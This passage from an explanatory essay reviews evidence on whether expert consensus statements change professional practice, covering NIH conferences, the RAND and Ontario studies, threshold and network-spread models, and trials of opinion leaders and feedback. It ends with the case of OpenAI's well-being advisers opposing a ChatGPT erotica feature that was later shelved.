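6. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud and the audience suggested changes. The panel revised it and met the press that afternoon.
7. NIH sent the statement to health agencies and to hospitals' directors of continuing education. The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published most of the statements.

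NIH had also tried panels with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but they tended to argue without reaching agreement. Neutral members agreed more easily. But they all heard the same speakers and received the same literature search, so even people with no stake in the answer could make the same mistake.

The rules also kept the statements from addressing some of the people who could have acted on them. NIH staff attended the private sessions partly to make sure the panel did not direct recommendations at particular people or agencies. Of 84 questions put to 12 panels in the early 1980s, only five concerned economics, law or ethics. In 1983 a panel considered whether liver transplants were still experimental. Its answer would largely determine whether insurers paid for them, but the conference barely discussed payment.

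Some of the advice was also disputed. In 1984 a panel advised all Americans from the age of two to eat less fat and cholesterol. Critics objected that a trial the panel relied on had tested a drug in high-risk men, and so provided little evidence about diet in children.

### What the patient records showed

Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989) reported the main findings of the RAND Corporation's evaluation of the programme in *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*. The researchers reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state. They checked 12 recommendations from four panels, which covered breast cancer surgery, hormone receptor tests on breast tumours, Caesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. They compared care in the 24 months before each conference with care 13 to 24 months after it.

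Sox gives the rates of compliance for four of the recommendations:

| Recommendation | First year | Second year, ending at the conference | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit, for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test each breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Allow a trial of labour for low-risk women with a previous Caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
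| Do a coronary angiogram at the first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Sox dates the follow-up slightly earlier, to the year that began nine months after each conference. If RAND's dates are right, the two projections for trial of labour given earlier rise to about 21% and 38%. The recorded 29% still falls between them.

The receptor test is the only one of the four that Sox thinks the conference appeared to affect, because compliance was significantly higher afterwards (86%) than in the two earlier years combined (an average of about 66%). But compliance had already reached 78% before the panel met. The share of tumours without a test fell by about half between the first two years, from 46% to 22%, then by only about a third, to 14%, over a longer interval. A trend that was slowing by itself could easily have produced the same figures.

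Across all the recommendations, compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before them. Some slowing is natural when most doctors already comply, but compliance at follow-up was still below 50% on six of the 11 criteria that Sox counts.

RAND's separate paper on breast cancer, *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990), covers 573 of the patients. It reports no change in surgeons' use of the recommended operation, or in whether they did a biopsy and discussed the options with the patient before operating. Doctors explicitly recorded the stage of the cancer before surgery for only 4% of patients, and after surgery for 29%. The recommended operation was for early-stage cancer, so poor records of stage made the advice harder to apply and audit.

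The study detected no change in breast surgery, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. If the 573 patients were spread evenly over the three periods, with 191 in each, the rise from 79% to 84% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The true change could then be anything from a fall of three points to a rise of 13.

High compliance was not always a good sign either. *Breast conservation, mastectomy and axillary surgery in New South Wales women* reports that by June 1990 another NIH panel had concluded that most women with early breast cancer should keep the breast, because they survived as well as women who had a mastectomy. RAND would have counted a surgeon who switched to the smaller operation early as noncompliant.

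*Utilization of Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Varies in the Treatment of Women* attributes the later shift to smaller operations largely to clinical trials and the 1990 conference. Dutch hospital records suggest that the trials alone could have produced much of this shift. In *Changes in use of breast-conserving therapy in years 1978-2000*, de Koning, van Dongen and van der Maas (1994) describe a modest rise in breast-conserving treatment after a trial's first publication in 1981 and a sharp rise between 1985 and 1990, after its second publication. By 1990, 36% of Dutch women with newly diagnosed invasive breast cancer were having breast-conserving treatment, and nearly all of the increase came before the American panel met.

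### How many doctors heard the message

A recommendation can't change the practice of doctors who never hear of it. In RAND's national survey, 41% of doctors had heard of the consensus programme, and far fewer were familiar with it. Kaluzny reports in *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements* that cancer specialists knew it best and family doctors least. Reading JAMA made no difference to awareness once the researchers allowed for specialty and type of practice. But in a separate study in St Louis, doctors who had received a statement by post were significantly more likely to know about the conference and its advice.

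In a similar Swedish programme, by contrast, 86% to 94% of doctors in the target groups knew about the conference that researchers asked about, but only about 7% to 10% said that it had changed their practice. Some of the others may already have been following the panel's advice. Better publicity could have achieved little more. If the doctors who didn't know about the conference had heard its advice and responded like the doctors who did, the share reporting a change would have risen by less than two percentage points.

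Comparing doctors who know about a conference with those who don't can also be misleading. In RAND's breast cancer data, the two groups differed in how far they complied with the recommendations, but Kaluzny reports that they had differed before the conference too. Doctors who keep up with research are likely both to hear of a conference and to have changed their practice already.

### What obstetricians claimed and what they did

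A Canadian consensus conference on Caesarean birth had advantages over the NIH panels. Its statement, released in June 1986, recommended fewer Caesareans. Hannah, Domnick Pierre and colleagues (1991) note that it gave clear guidelines and that several professional organisations endorsed it. To study what happened next in Ontario, the health policy researcher Jonathan Lomas and his colleagues (1989) surveyed hospitals and obstetricians before and after the release, and compared the answers with discharge records.

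| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstetricians aware of the guidelines | 87–94% |
| Obstetricians who agreed with them | 82.5–85% |
| Correct answers about their content | 67% |
| Hospitals and obstetricians who said they had changed practice because of them | One third |
| Caesarean rate that obstetricians reported for women with a previous Caesarean | Fell from 72.2% to 61.1% |
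| Caesarean rates in hospital records after the release | 15–49% higher than obstetricians reported |

The records showed only a slight change from the earlier upward trend. The gap of 15% to 49% is relative to the reported rate, so if it applied to the 61.1% that obstetricians reported for women with a previous Caesarean, the true rate would have been between 70% and 91%.

The obstetricians had mostly agreed with the recommendations even before their release. Lomas and his colleagues concluded that guidelines may make doctors more willing to change, but are unlikely to change practice quickly unless somebody adds incentives or removes disincentives. They thought this should happen mainly at the local level.

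The gap between claims and records matters for any survey of compliance. If doctors had always understated their Caesarean rates by the same amount, a survey would get the level wrong but still measure the change correctly. In general,

$$\text{reported change} = \text{real change} + \text{change in reporting error}$$

In Ontario, obstetricians reported a fall of 11 percentage points, but the records showed little improvement. Most of the reported fall must therefore have come from a change in reporting error, as one would expect if obstetricians had learned the correct answer from the guidelines. They were not necessarily lying, since people who have resolved to do fewer operations may remember the ones they avoided better than the ones they performed. The doctors who answered the survey may also have differed from those who didn't.

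An institution that surveys its staff soon after announcing a policy will tend to find an improvement whether or not there is one. To tell whether practice has changed, it needs records that staff create for another purpose, such as discharge summaries, or observers who can see the work.

Surveys can help to show which doctors are furthest from a recommendation, because RAND found that the practices doctors said they preferred were strongly related to what they did. Surveys are less reliable for explaining why doctors changed their practice. Fineberg, in *Effects of Clinical Evaluation on the Diffusion of Medical Technology*, warns that the influences doctors name may differ from those that affected them, and that a questionnaire omitting "talking with colleagues" will probably make colleagues look unimportant.

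### Wording that doctors can follow

Early critics of the NIH programme feared that panels would agree only on bland generalities. *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983* (Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler, 1984) analysed 24 statements and identified three styles. Discursive statements were long and abstract and made few recommendations. Scholarly statements described the latest evidence in detail, and didactic ones gave doctors practical instructions.

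The researchers recommended writing consensus statements in the didactic style, with specific actions for different kinds of patient. They expected this style to influence doctors more, but their study did not test this. NIH later asked panels to add a short section of conclusions and recommendations. Twice, a science writer joined a panel to help with the text, but the panellists would not accept the editing.

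Later research supports the preference for specific advice. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed 67% of clear recommendations but only 35% of vague ones. The paper gives "if clinically appropriate" as an example of wording that leaves a doctor unsure what to do.

Clear recommendations may be about simpler tasks, which doctors would perform more often however the panel worded them. But if wording caused the whole difference in how often doctors follow clear and vague recommendations, it would be worth risking some disagreement on the panel to get a clear text. Suppose doctors follow vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. A panel that agreed on a clear text only 52% of the time would do as well overall as one that always agreed on a vague text, since $0.52 \times 0.67$ is about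 0.35.

Experiments avoid this problem by giving doctors different advice about the same cases. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes one by Shekelle and colleagues, who gave doctors written descriptions of patients along with either specific or non-specific guidelines. Doctors with specific guidelines ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer inappropriate ones. The patients were imaginary, so the experiment measured what doctors said they would do. But both groups had the same chance to give flattering answers, so the difference between them is more informative than either group's score.

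Explaining the reasons for a recommendation may also help. *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* reports that therapists were more willing to follow advice that explained whom it was for and why it mattered, as well as what to do. However, greater willingness does not necessarily change what therapists do in practice.

### Why doctors don't follow guidelines they accept

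In 1999 the paediatrician Michael Cabana and his colleagues reviewed surveys of why doctors don't follow guidelines, and sorted the reasons into seven barriers:

- **Knowledge:** doctors may be unaware that the guideline exists, or unfamiliar with what it contains.
- **Attitudes:** they may disagree with it, doubt that they can carry it out, doubt that it will help the patient, or be unable to overcome the inertia of their usual practice.
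- **Behaviour:** external obstacles may stop them, such as a patient who refuses, a lack of time or equipment, or a guideline that is awkward to use.

In Ontario, nearly all obstetricians knew about the advice and most agreed with it. Their scores on its content suggest that unfamiliarity may partly explain why it did not change their practice more, but habit and external obstacles are more likely explanations. Similarly, in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, 97% of Dutch general practitioners called their national guidelines useful and 94% thought the guidelines rested on sound evidence, but 35% had difficulty changing their routines to follow them.

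Doctors often can't remove an external obstacle by themselves. Fineberg describes a study of three new practices in anaesthesia. Anaesthetists could adopt two of them individually, but the third, removing waste gases from the operating theatre, required a decision by the hospital. The delay between learning of a practice and adopting it was several years longer for waste-gas removal than for the other two.

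Cabana's classification helps a panel work out where its advice might fail, but it doesn't show how much each barrier matters. It rests on doctors' own accounts, and a doctor may find it easier to blame lack of time than habit. Trials that remove one barrier and check patients' records provide better evidence of how much that barrier matters.

### Could the studies have missed an effect?

RAND followed practice for at most two years after each conference, in ten hospitals in one state. *The Consensus Development Program* (Sherman, Potosky and colleagues, 1992) used a wider source, the National Cancer Institute's tumour registries, to examine a 1987 conference on prostate cancer. The share of eligible patients who received the recommended treatments did not rise faster after the conference than before. Sherman and two of his three co-authors worked at NIH, so they had little reason to play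 down the programme's success.

A longer follow-up would give advice more time to work, but its effect would be harder to isolate because new trials, new equipment and changes in payment would also affect practice. The evidence can change too. NIH held another conference on vaginal birth after Caesarean in March 2010, thirty years after the first panel considered it.

Panels might also influence doctors indirectly. Fineberg points out that regulators and insurers use medical evaluations in their own decisions, which have a powerful effect on practice. A doctor could change how they practice in response to an insurer's new rule without hearing of the panel behind it. A survey of awareness would miss this effect, but patient records would show it if the change came during the follow-up period.

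Norway is the best example of this route. After a consensus conference on ultrasound in pregnancy, the average number of scans per woman fell. But the national Health Directorate had endorsed the conference's statement as the country's guideline, and Kaluzny thinks such outside factors may have contributed more to the fall than the statement itself. The panel may still deserve part of the credit, since its statement gave the directorate a guideline to endorse.

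In 1990, an Institute of Medicine committee made proposals that would have helped NIH use this indirect route. In *Recommendations for Program Structure*, the committee urged NIH to address costs and ethics so that insurers and policymakers could use the statements. It also wanted NIH to say explicitly that the programme's ultimate goal was to change behaviour. The official purpose was to advance understanding and be useful to doctors and the public, which a panel could achieve without changing anyone's practice.

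Medical consensus statements may have had small, slow or indirect effects, but there is little evidence that they changed practice by themselves. Lomas (1991) reviewed the field in *Words without action?* and reported that existing evaluations had found little or no evidence that consensus recommendations led to action.

### The end of the programme

NIH continued the conferences for more than two decades after these studies. In January 2012 the NIH Office of Disease Prevention absorbed the office that ran them and said it expected to hold fewer. It formally retired the programme in 2013, after more than 160 statements. The NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* explains that many other organisations, such as the Cochrane Collaboration and the US Preventive Services Task Force, now reviewed medical evidence. It adds that professional bodies had used the statements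 to write their own guidelines. The successor programme, Pathways to Prevention, identifies gaps in research, so it gives researchers more to act on than it gives practising doctors.

The gap between evidence-based recommendations and professional practice has outlasted the programme. Oxman (2025), in a history of efforts to evaluate medical treatments, still lists it among the challenges facing health care. A single current rate of adherence would be hard to interpret because it would depend so much on which recommendations researchers counted. The Dutch general practitioners, for example, thought that they followed 77% of their guidelines' key recommendations on average, but the figure was 94% for referring patients to specialists and 57% for education and rehabilitation. These are the doctors' own estimates, and the Ontario records give good reason to suspect that the true rates were lower.

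## How a recommendation spreads among practitioners, and what speeds it

Most of Ontario's obstetricians agreed that they should do fewer Caesareans, but hospital records showed little change in practice. One possible reason is that doctors look at what other doctors do. The first obstetrician in a hospital to let women attempt a vaginal birth after a Caesarean will face the questions alone if something goes wrong, while the tenth can point to nine colleagues who do the same.

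The American sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person an adoption threshold, the number or share of peers who must already be doing something before that person will do it. At the threshold, the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks, so a person's threshold depends on their circumstances as well as their opinions. For example, Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike.

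Mark Granovetter's main example of a threshold model was a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 doctors deciding whether to follow a guideline. A doctor's threshold is the number of others who must follow the guideline before that doctor will. Suppose one doctor has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first acts without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the second. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 follow the guideline. If the doctor with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first doctor would follow the guideline, because nobody would be willing to go second.

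An observer would probably conclude that the first group believed in the guideline and the second rejected it, although 99 of the 100 doctors are the same in both groups.

A campaign can also change many minds without changing what anyone does. The average threshold in the second group is about 50. Cutting the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant doctors to 10 would lower it to about 17, but still only one doctor would act. Persuading one of the two doctors with a threshold of 2 to go second would instead bring in all 100.

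Chance also affects whether a recommendation spreads. Granovetter imagined drawing groups of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of the groups would contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody willing to go second, so in about half the groups at most one person would act. He thought this might explain why the same family planning programme could succeed in one area and fail in another where people had nearly the same average preferences.

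Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to gaps in the thresholds. Suppose each of the two doctors with a threshold of 2 has a 10% chance, on any day, of acting when only one colleague has. The chance that both hold back for ten days is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the guideline will probably spread. A gap is more serious when several consecutive thresholds are missing, or when acting early could end a career.

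### Agreement that colleagues cannot see

The people in Granovetter's model know how many others have acted, but colleagues' opinions are harder to observe. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately agree with something, but each believes that the others don't. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that students at Princeton were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

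Suppose 12 surgeons all favour a new checklist. Each would use it if at least half of the others approved, but guesses that only three do. Nobody uses it, and each surgeon takes the others' inaction as a sign that the guess was right.

A secret ballot with published results could solve this problem in a day, but only if the surgeons were worried about one another's opinions. The officers who answered the PROVN study in Vietnam knew that they all admired it, but kept quiet because of their commander. A ballot also would not lower a threshold that comes from a real risk, such as a lawsuit. To tell these cases apart, a survey has to cover both what practitioners think and what they believe their colleagues think.

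### When one contact is not enough

News of a job vacancy can travel by simple spread, in which contact with one person who knows is enough. A practice that is costly, risky or unfamiliar may need complex spread, in which people take it up only after contact with several others who already have.

News spreads furthest when panel members know different people, but a change in practice can spread further when their contacts overlap. Suppose a panel has eight members, and each knows ten people outside it. If no two members know the same outsider, the panel can pass news to 80 people. But if people need two contacts before they change what they do, none of the 80 will change. If the same 80 ties led to only 20 outsiders, each knowing four members, all 20 might change.

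Each member of the panel hears the case from seven colleagues, so a close-knit group of experts can convince itself quickly but almost nobody else. Its members may also overestimate how persuasive the argument is because they forget how many times they heard it.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested whether overlapping ties help a behaviour to spread. The sociologist Damon Centola built online health communities and placed participants, about 1,500 according to The Journalist's Resource, in either clustered or random networks. In the clustered networks, a participant's contacts tended to be connected to one another, while in the random networks they were scattered across the community. The behaviour was signing up to a health forum, and participants received an email when one of their contacts signed up.

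University of Toronto Scarborough's *How do social networks affect the spread of behavior?* reports that the behaviour studied reached an average of 54% of participants in clustered networks and 38% in random ones. In *Social networks influence health behaviors* (2010), Centola suggests that campaigns for medical screening might do best in closely clustered communities.

Centola's experiment doesn't show that people always need prompting from several contacts before they adopt a new behaviour, because 38% is still a large share and signing up to a forum is quick and free. A surgeon would presumably need more reassurance before giving up a familiar operation, but Centola didn't test anything so demanding.

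Clustering helped in this experiment because the clusters overlapped, so people in one also had contacts in the next. A panel of experts who mostly talk to one another is isolated because it has the dense ties without the overlap. If its members have time for only a few visits, the panel may do better to send three of them to one hospital department than to send one to each of three.

### How large a committed minority has to be

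People who follow a convention have a reason to keep it, because everyone else does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how many people it takes to overturn a convention. Ten groups of 20 participants had a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers' confederates pushed for an alternative. Everyone in a group could interact with everyone else, and the researchers varied the proportion of confederates.

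The Field Guide's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* describes a sharp threshold at roughly a quarter of the group. Minorities smaller than that failed to change the convention, while those that reached it consistently succeeded.

A simplified calculation shows why a few extra people can matter. Suppose participants remember what their last 12 partners said and copy the majority. The chance that at least seven of those 12 were confederates is about 1 in 1,500 if 15% of partners are confederates, and about 1 in 70 if 25% are. Each person who switches then makes the alternative look more common to everyone else, which makes further switches more likely.

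Centola and his colleagues expect the critical mass to depend on the setting, so a quarter is not a general rule. In their setting, nobody had a reason to prefer the old word except that others used it, whereas surgeons may believe in the old operation, earn more from it or lack training in the new one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* says that a shortage of experimental data has made it hard to predict when a society will reach its tipping point.

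Centola was more hopeful about workplaces in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, where he said that companies could eliminate sexism from their office culture "if only a few more people join the cause". But some employees may benefit from a sexist culture and defend it, and the experiment had no managers who could punish the minority.

Most advisory groups are also far too small to spread a recommendation through a large organisation on their own. Ten advisers make up a quarter of a department of 40, but only 0.5% of an organisation of 2,000. They would have to recruit other staff or concentrate on one department at a time.

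### The trial of opinion leaders in Canadian hospitals

After his Ontario survey, Jonathan Lomas helped to run a randomised trial of two ways to change practice locally. The trial, published in 1991, covered 76 doctors at 16 Canadian community hospitals and concerned women who had previously had a Caesarean and could safely attempt a vaginal birth. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a Cochrane Collaboration review of such trials, describes its design.

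All 16 hospitals received educational materials. Four also had an opinion leader, a local doctor whom colleagues had named in a questionnaire as influential. The opinion leaders taught the other doctors, formally and informally, over 12 months. Another four hospitals had audit and feedback, which means measuring professionals' performance and showing them how it compares with a standard. The researchers checked patients' charts 24 months after the trial began.

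| What the hospitals received | Hospitals | Eligible women who attempted a vaginal birth | Eligible women who had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and an opinion leader | 4 | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Materials and audit and feedback | 4 | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| Materials only | 8 | 28.3% | 14.5% |

The hospitals with an opinion leader had about 11 more vaginal births per 100 eligible women than the hospitals with materials only. Feedback didn't seem to help.

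These results are less certain than the number of patients suggests. The researchers assigned whole hospitals to each group but analysed the patients as if they were independent, which Flodgren and colleagues count as an error. Women at the same hospital see the same doctors, so their treatment tends to be similar. The researchers reviewed 3,552 charts, an average of 222 per hospital. By the formula given earlier for experts with correlated errors, if the correlation between patients at the same hospital were only 0.05, those 222 would provide as much information as about 18 independent patients. The difference of 11 percentage points in vaginal births would then have a margin of error of about 11 points.

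Even so, such an effect is plausible. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has. So far 48 of 100 people have joined, so he stays out if he gives everyone equal weight. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts each friend twice, the rioters' share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. A practitioner could likewise give a respected colleague as much weight as several strangers on a national panel.

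### What the larger reviews found

Flodgren and colleagues found 24 randomised trials of opinion leaders and could use 18 of them to estimate the effect on practice. The analysis in Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers research up to June 2020. It includes 292 trials, 177 of which compared feedback with no feedback on a suitable measure.

| Method | Trials behind the estimate | Median gain in recommended practice | Middle half of results |
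|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leaders, alone or with other methods | 18 | 10.8 percentage points | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Audit and feedback, often with other methods | 177 | 2.7 percentage points | 0.0 to 8.6 |

The table probably exaggerates the difference between opinion leaders and feedback by showing opinion leaders as four times as effective. The feedback review also calculated an average of 6.2 points, which gives larger trials more weight. In most of the opinion leader trials, the hospitals also received something else, such as workshops or reminders.

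Three trials better show what opinion leaders add, because in each trial both groups received feedback but only one had opinion leaders. In Flodgren and colleagues' figures, opinion leaders changed the result by −2 points for surgeons discussing breast cancer treatments with patients, +7 for the care of unstable angina and +13 for heart attacks. Opinion leaders seem to help on average, but the effect varies too much for a hospital to rely on it.

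In the heart attack trial, the effect also depended on the task. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) report that opinion leaders and feedback sped up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers. These methods did not increase elderly patients' treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, which were effective but riskier. The use of lidocaine, an outdated preventive treatment, fell by about half whether or not a hospital had opinion leaders.

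The largest gain came from a trial at 19 maternity hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay. Teams of respected birth attendants ran workshops, visited colleagues one on one, and set up reminders and monthly feedback. The use of oxytocin to prevent bleeding after birth rose from 2% to 84%, compared with 3% to 12% in the other hospitals. The same teams also tried to reduce episiotomies (cuts to widen the birth canal), but the share of women who avoided one rose only 12 points more than at the other hospitals. Birth attendants may find it easier to add an injection than to give up a cut they have always made. Oxytocin use also had more room to improve, because hardly anyone was using it before.

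Patients can also prevent a change that professionals support. In another trial, nurses tried to reduce the use of epidural anaesthesia during labour, but more women had epidurals in the hospitals with opinion leaders. That difference may have existed before the trial. Flodgren and colleagues also suggest that some women saw an epidural as better care.

Both reviews rate the certainty of the evidence on practice as moderate. The evidence on patients' health is much weaker, and none of the opinion leader trials reported costs. Most of these trials also lack the detail another hospital would need to copy what the opinion leaders did.

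The estimated effect of feedback has fallen as trials have accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median gain of 7 points in the 2003 Cochrane review, and *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* gives 4.3 points in a later review of 140 trials. The median in the latest review is 2.7 points. Some of the fall may come from the method, since the latest review collected results for every practice that a trial targeted.

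Feedback tends to work better when it covers the individual's performance rather than the team's, compares that person with the best performers, and includes a specific plan for improvement. It also tends to work better when a respected colleague delivers it, so feedback and the use of respected colleagues may be most useful together. These patterns mostly come from comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback to professionals had smaller effects.

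*Translating guidelines into practice*, an older review, ranked the methods similarly, rating mailings and traditional lectures as weak, feedback as moderately effective, and reminders and individual teaching visits as relatively strong. A panel that publishes its report and mails it to everyone is therefore relying on one of the weakest methods.

### What a few percentage points mean

A gain of 2.7 percentage points means 27 more patients in every 1,000 receive the recommended care. If 600 received it before, 627 do now, and 373 still don't. A gain of 10.8 points would raise the number receiving it from 600 to 708.

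Whether this is worth the effort depends on the treatment and the number of patients. Suppose a treatment saves one life for every 50 people who receive it. At a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, the 27 extra treatments would save about one life every two years, which the staff would probably never notice. In a country with a million such patients, the same proportional gain would save about 540 lives a year.

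An improvement of a few percentage points matters much less when a single failure can cause a disaster. If staff skip a safety check 40% of the time, a campaign that reduces this to 37% has hardly made the organisation safer. The organisation needs a way to enforce the check, such as equipment that won't start until someone has done it.

### Where a few executives decide

The health professionals in the Cochrane trials make similar decisions about many patients and have considerable freedom in each. In a company, five executives may decide only once whether to delay a product. The median gain of 10.8 points does not measure how much a respected colleague would raise the chance that those five agree.

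The explanations for how recommendations spread among doctors may apply to companies better than the figures do. Executives can also have thresholds for how many others must act before they will. One may support a delay but not want to be the first to propose it, and five rival companies may each be willing to adopt a costly precaution once enough of the others have. As with the 100 doctors, the precaution may not spread beyond the first company if no other is willing to go second, so advisers should concentrate on finding a company that is.

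Pluralistic ignorance could also occur on a board, where directors have reason to hide their doubts from a confident chief executive. The chair could collect written opinions before the discussion. This would take little effort, though these trials provide no evidence that it works.

The research on opinion leaders suggests that advisers should look for an advocate whom the executives see as a peer. In all but one of the 24 trials, opinion leaders taught members of their own profession. The closest equivalent for a chief executive may be another chief executive or a trusted board member, while a panel of outside scientists is a poor match.

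Centola's tipping point is the hardest result to apply to leaders' decisions. His participants were equals, and each could change the convention only by persuading others. A chief executive can overrule a quarter of the staff, unless the company can't easily replace them. The result is more relevant after leaders have adopted a recommendation, when a committed minority in each department may determine whether colleagues take the new rule seriously.

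Feedback is also more useful at that stage. A company could measure how often each manager's team completes a required safety review, and show managers how they compare with the best teams. But this works only if each team has many comparable events. A team that launches two products a year can only have an annual completion rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so it would take years to tell a real improvement from chance.

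## Outside advisory councils at technology companies

Technology companies also ask outside specialists for advice, but they seldom publish it. In three cases, enough became public for outsiders to compare the advice with what the company did: OpenAI's council on well-being, the ethics board of Axon (which makes Tasers and police body cameras), and a council that Google set up and dissolved in 2019. In each case it helps to know who chose the members, what they could see, when the company consulted them, and whether anyone outside the company heard their advice.

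### A council and a plan for erotica on the same day

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, mostly from psychology and medicine, including Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

OpenAI itself picked the members of its council on well-being and AI. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company's announcement, says their role is to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally that year, for example about parental controls. The council first met the week before the announcement, to go through OpenAI's current work and meet the teams it would advise.

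Hours after the company presented the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned his staff. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the New York Times it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being. By then Altman had already promised the feature, so dropping it on the council's advice would have meant a public reversal.

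The company probably did not intend the council as cover for erotica, because a company with that aim would probably have told its own staff about both announcements. The timing alone could suggest that it was using expertise symbolically, to reassure people about a plan the council had no part in.

OpenAI banned erotic content in late 2021, after an adventure game built on its models sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they hadn't asked for. Altman's main argument for lifting the ban was that adults should decide for themselves. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote (Fortune, 2025). Some employees also worried that the ban relied on the same reasoning as older bans on once-taboo topics, such as LGBT content.

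OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What the advisers objected to

Public knowledge of the council's advice to OpenAI comes from anonymous sources in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had expressed strong reservations about allowing sexual chats in ChatGPT, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. At a meeting in January 2026, they were furious and unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would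 find ways into the sexual chats. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

The council published nothing. The Decoder says that the members voted, but the Wall Street Journal says only that they were unanimous. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members were opposed, though it is unclear who attended the meeting.

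OpenAI had good reason to take the objection seriously, because it had chosen these advisers itself. Their opposition was more informative than the same view from a group that campaigns against pornography. If Przybylski was there and agreed, his view would be especially informative, since he is known for research that found only weak links between screen use and well-being. However, experts on mental health have no special authority on how much risk adults should be free to take, just as the physicists of 1949 had none on world opinion.

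The evidence about emotional dependence was limited. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused those outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more. The study also wasn't about erotica.

The concern about minors was easier to check. The Journal's sources said that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so some 12 million of them could have reached the erotic chats, although many would not have tried. If the system had also let in every adult among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, minors would have made up about 1.7% of the people with access. That share is small, but even a 1% error rate would have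 let in a million minors.

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. She said the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and had a plan to monitor long-term effects. The company would also allow only text, which she called smut rather than pornography. These measures address part of the concern about dependence, but they do little for minors the system misclassifies as adults.

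### The delay and the indefinite hold

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now". eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reports that OpenAI told Axios it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the experience right would take more time. The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay.

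Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the report. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers had trouble retraining models built to avoid sexual content. When they used sexual material for the retraining, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, that were hard to filter out.

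OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would not decide about the feature until long-term studies had looked at how erotic conversations and emotional attachment affect users. When AFP asked for comment, a spokesperson had nothing to add, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

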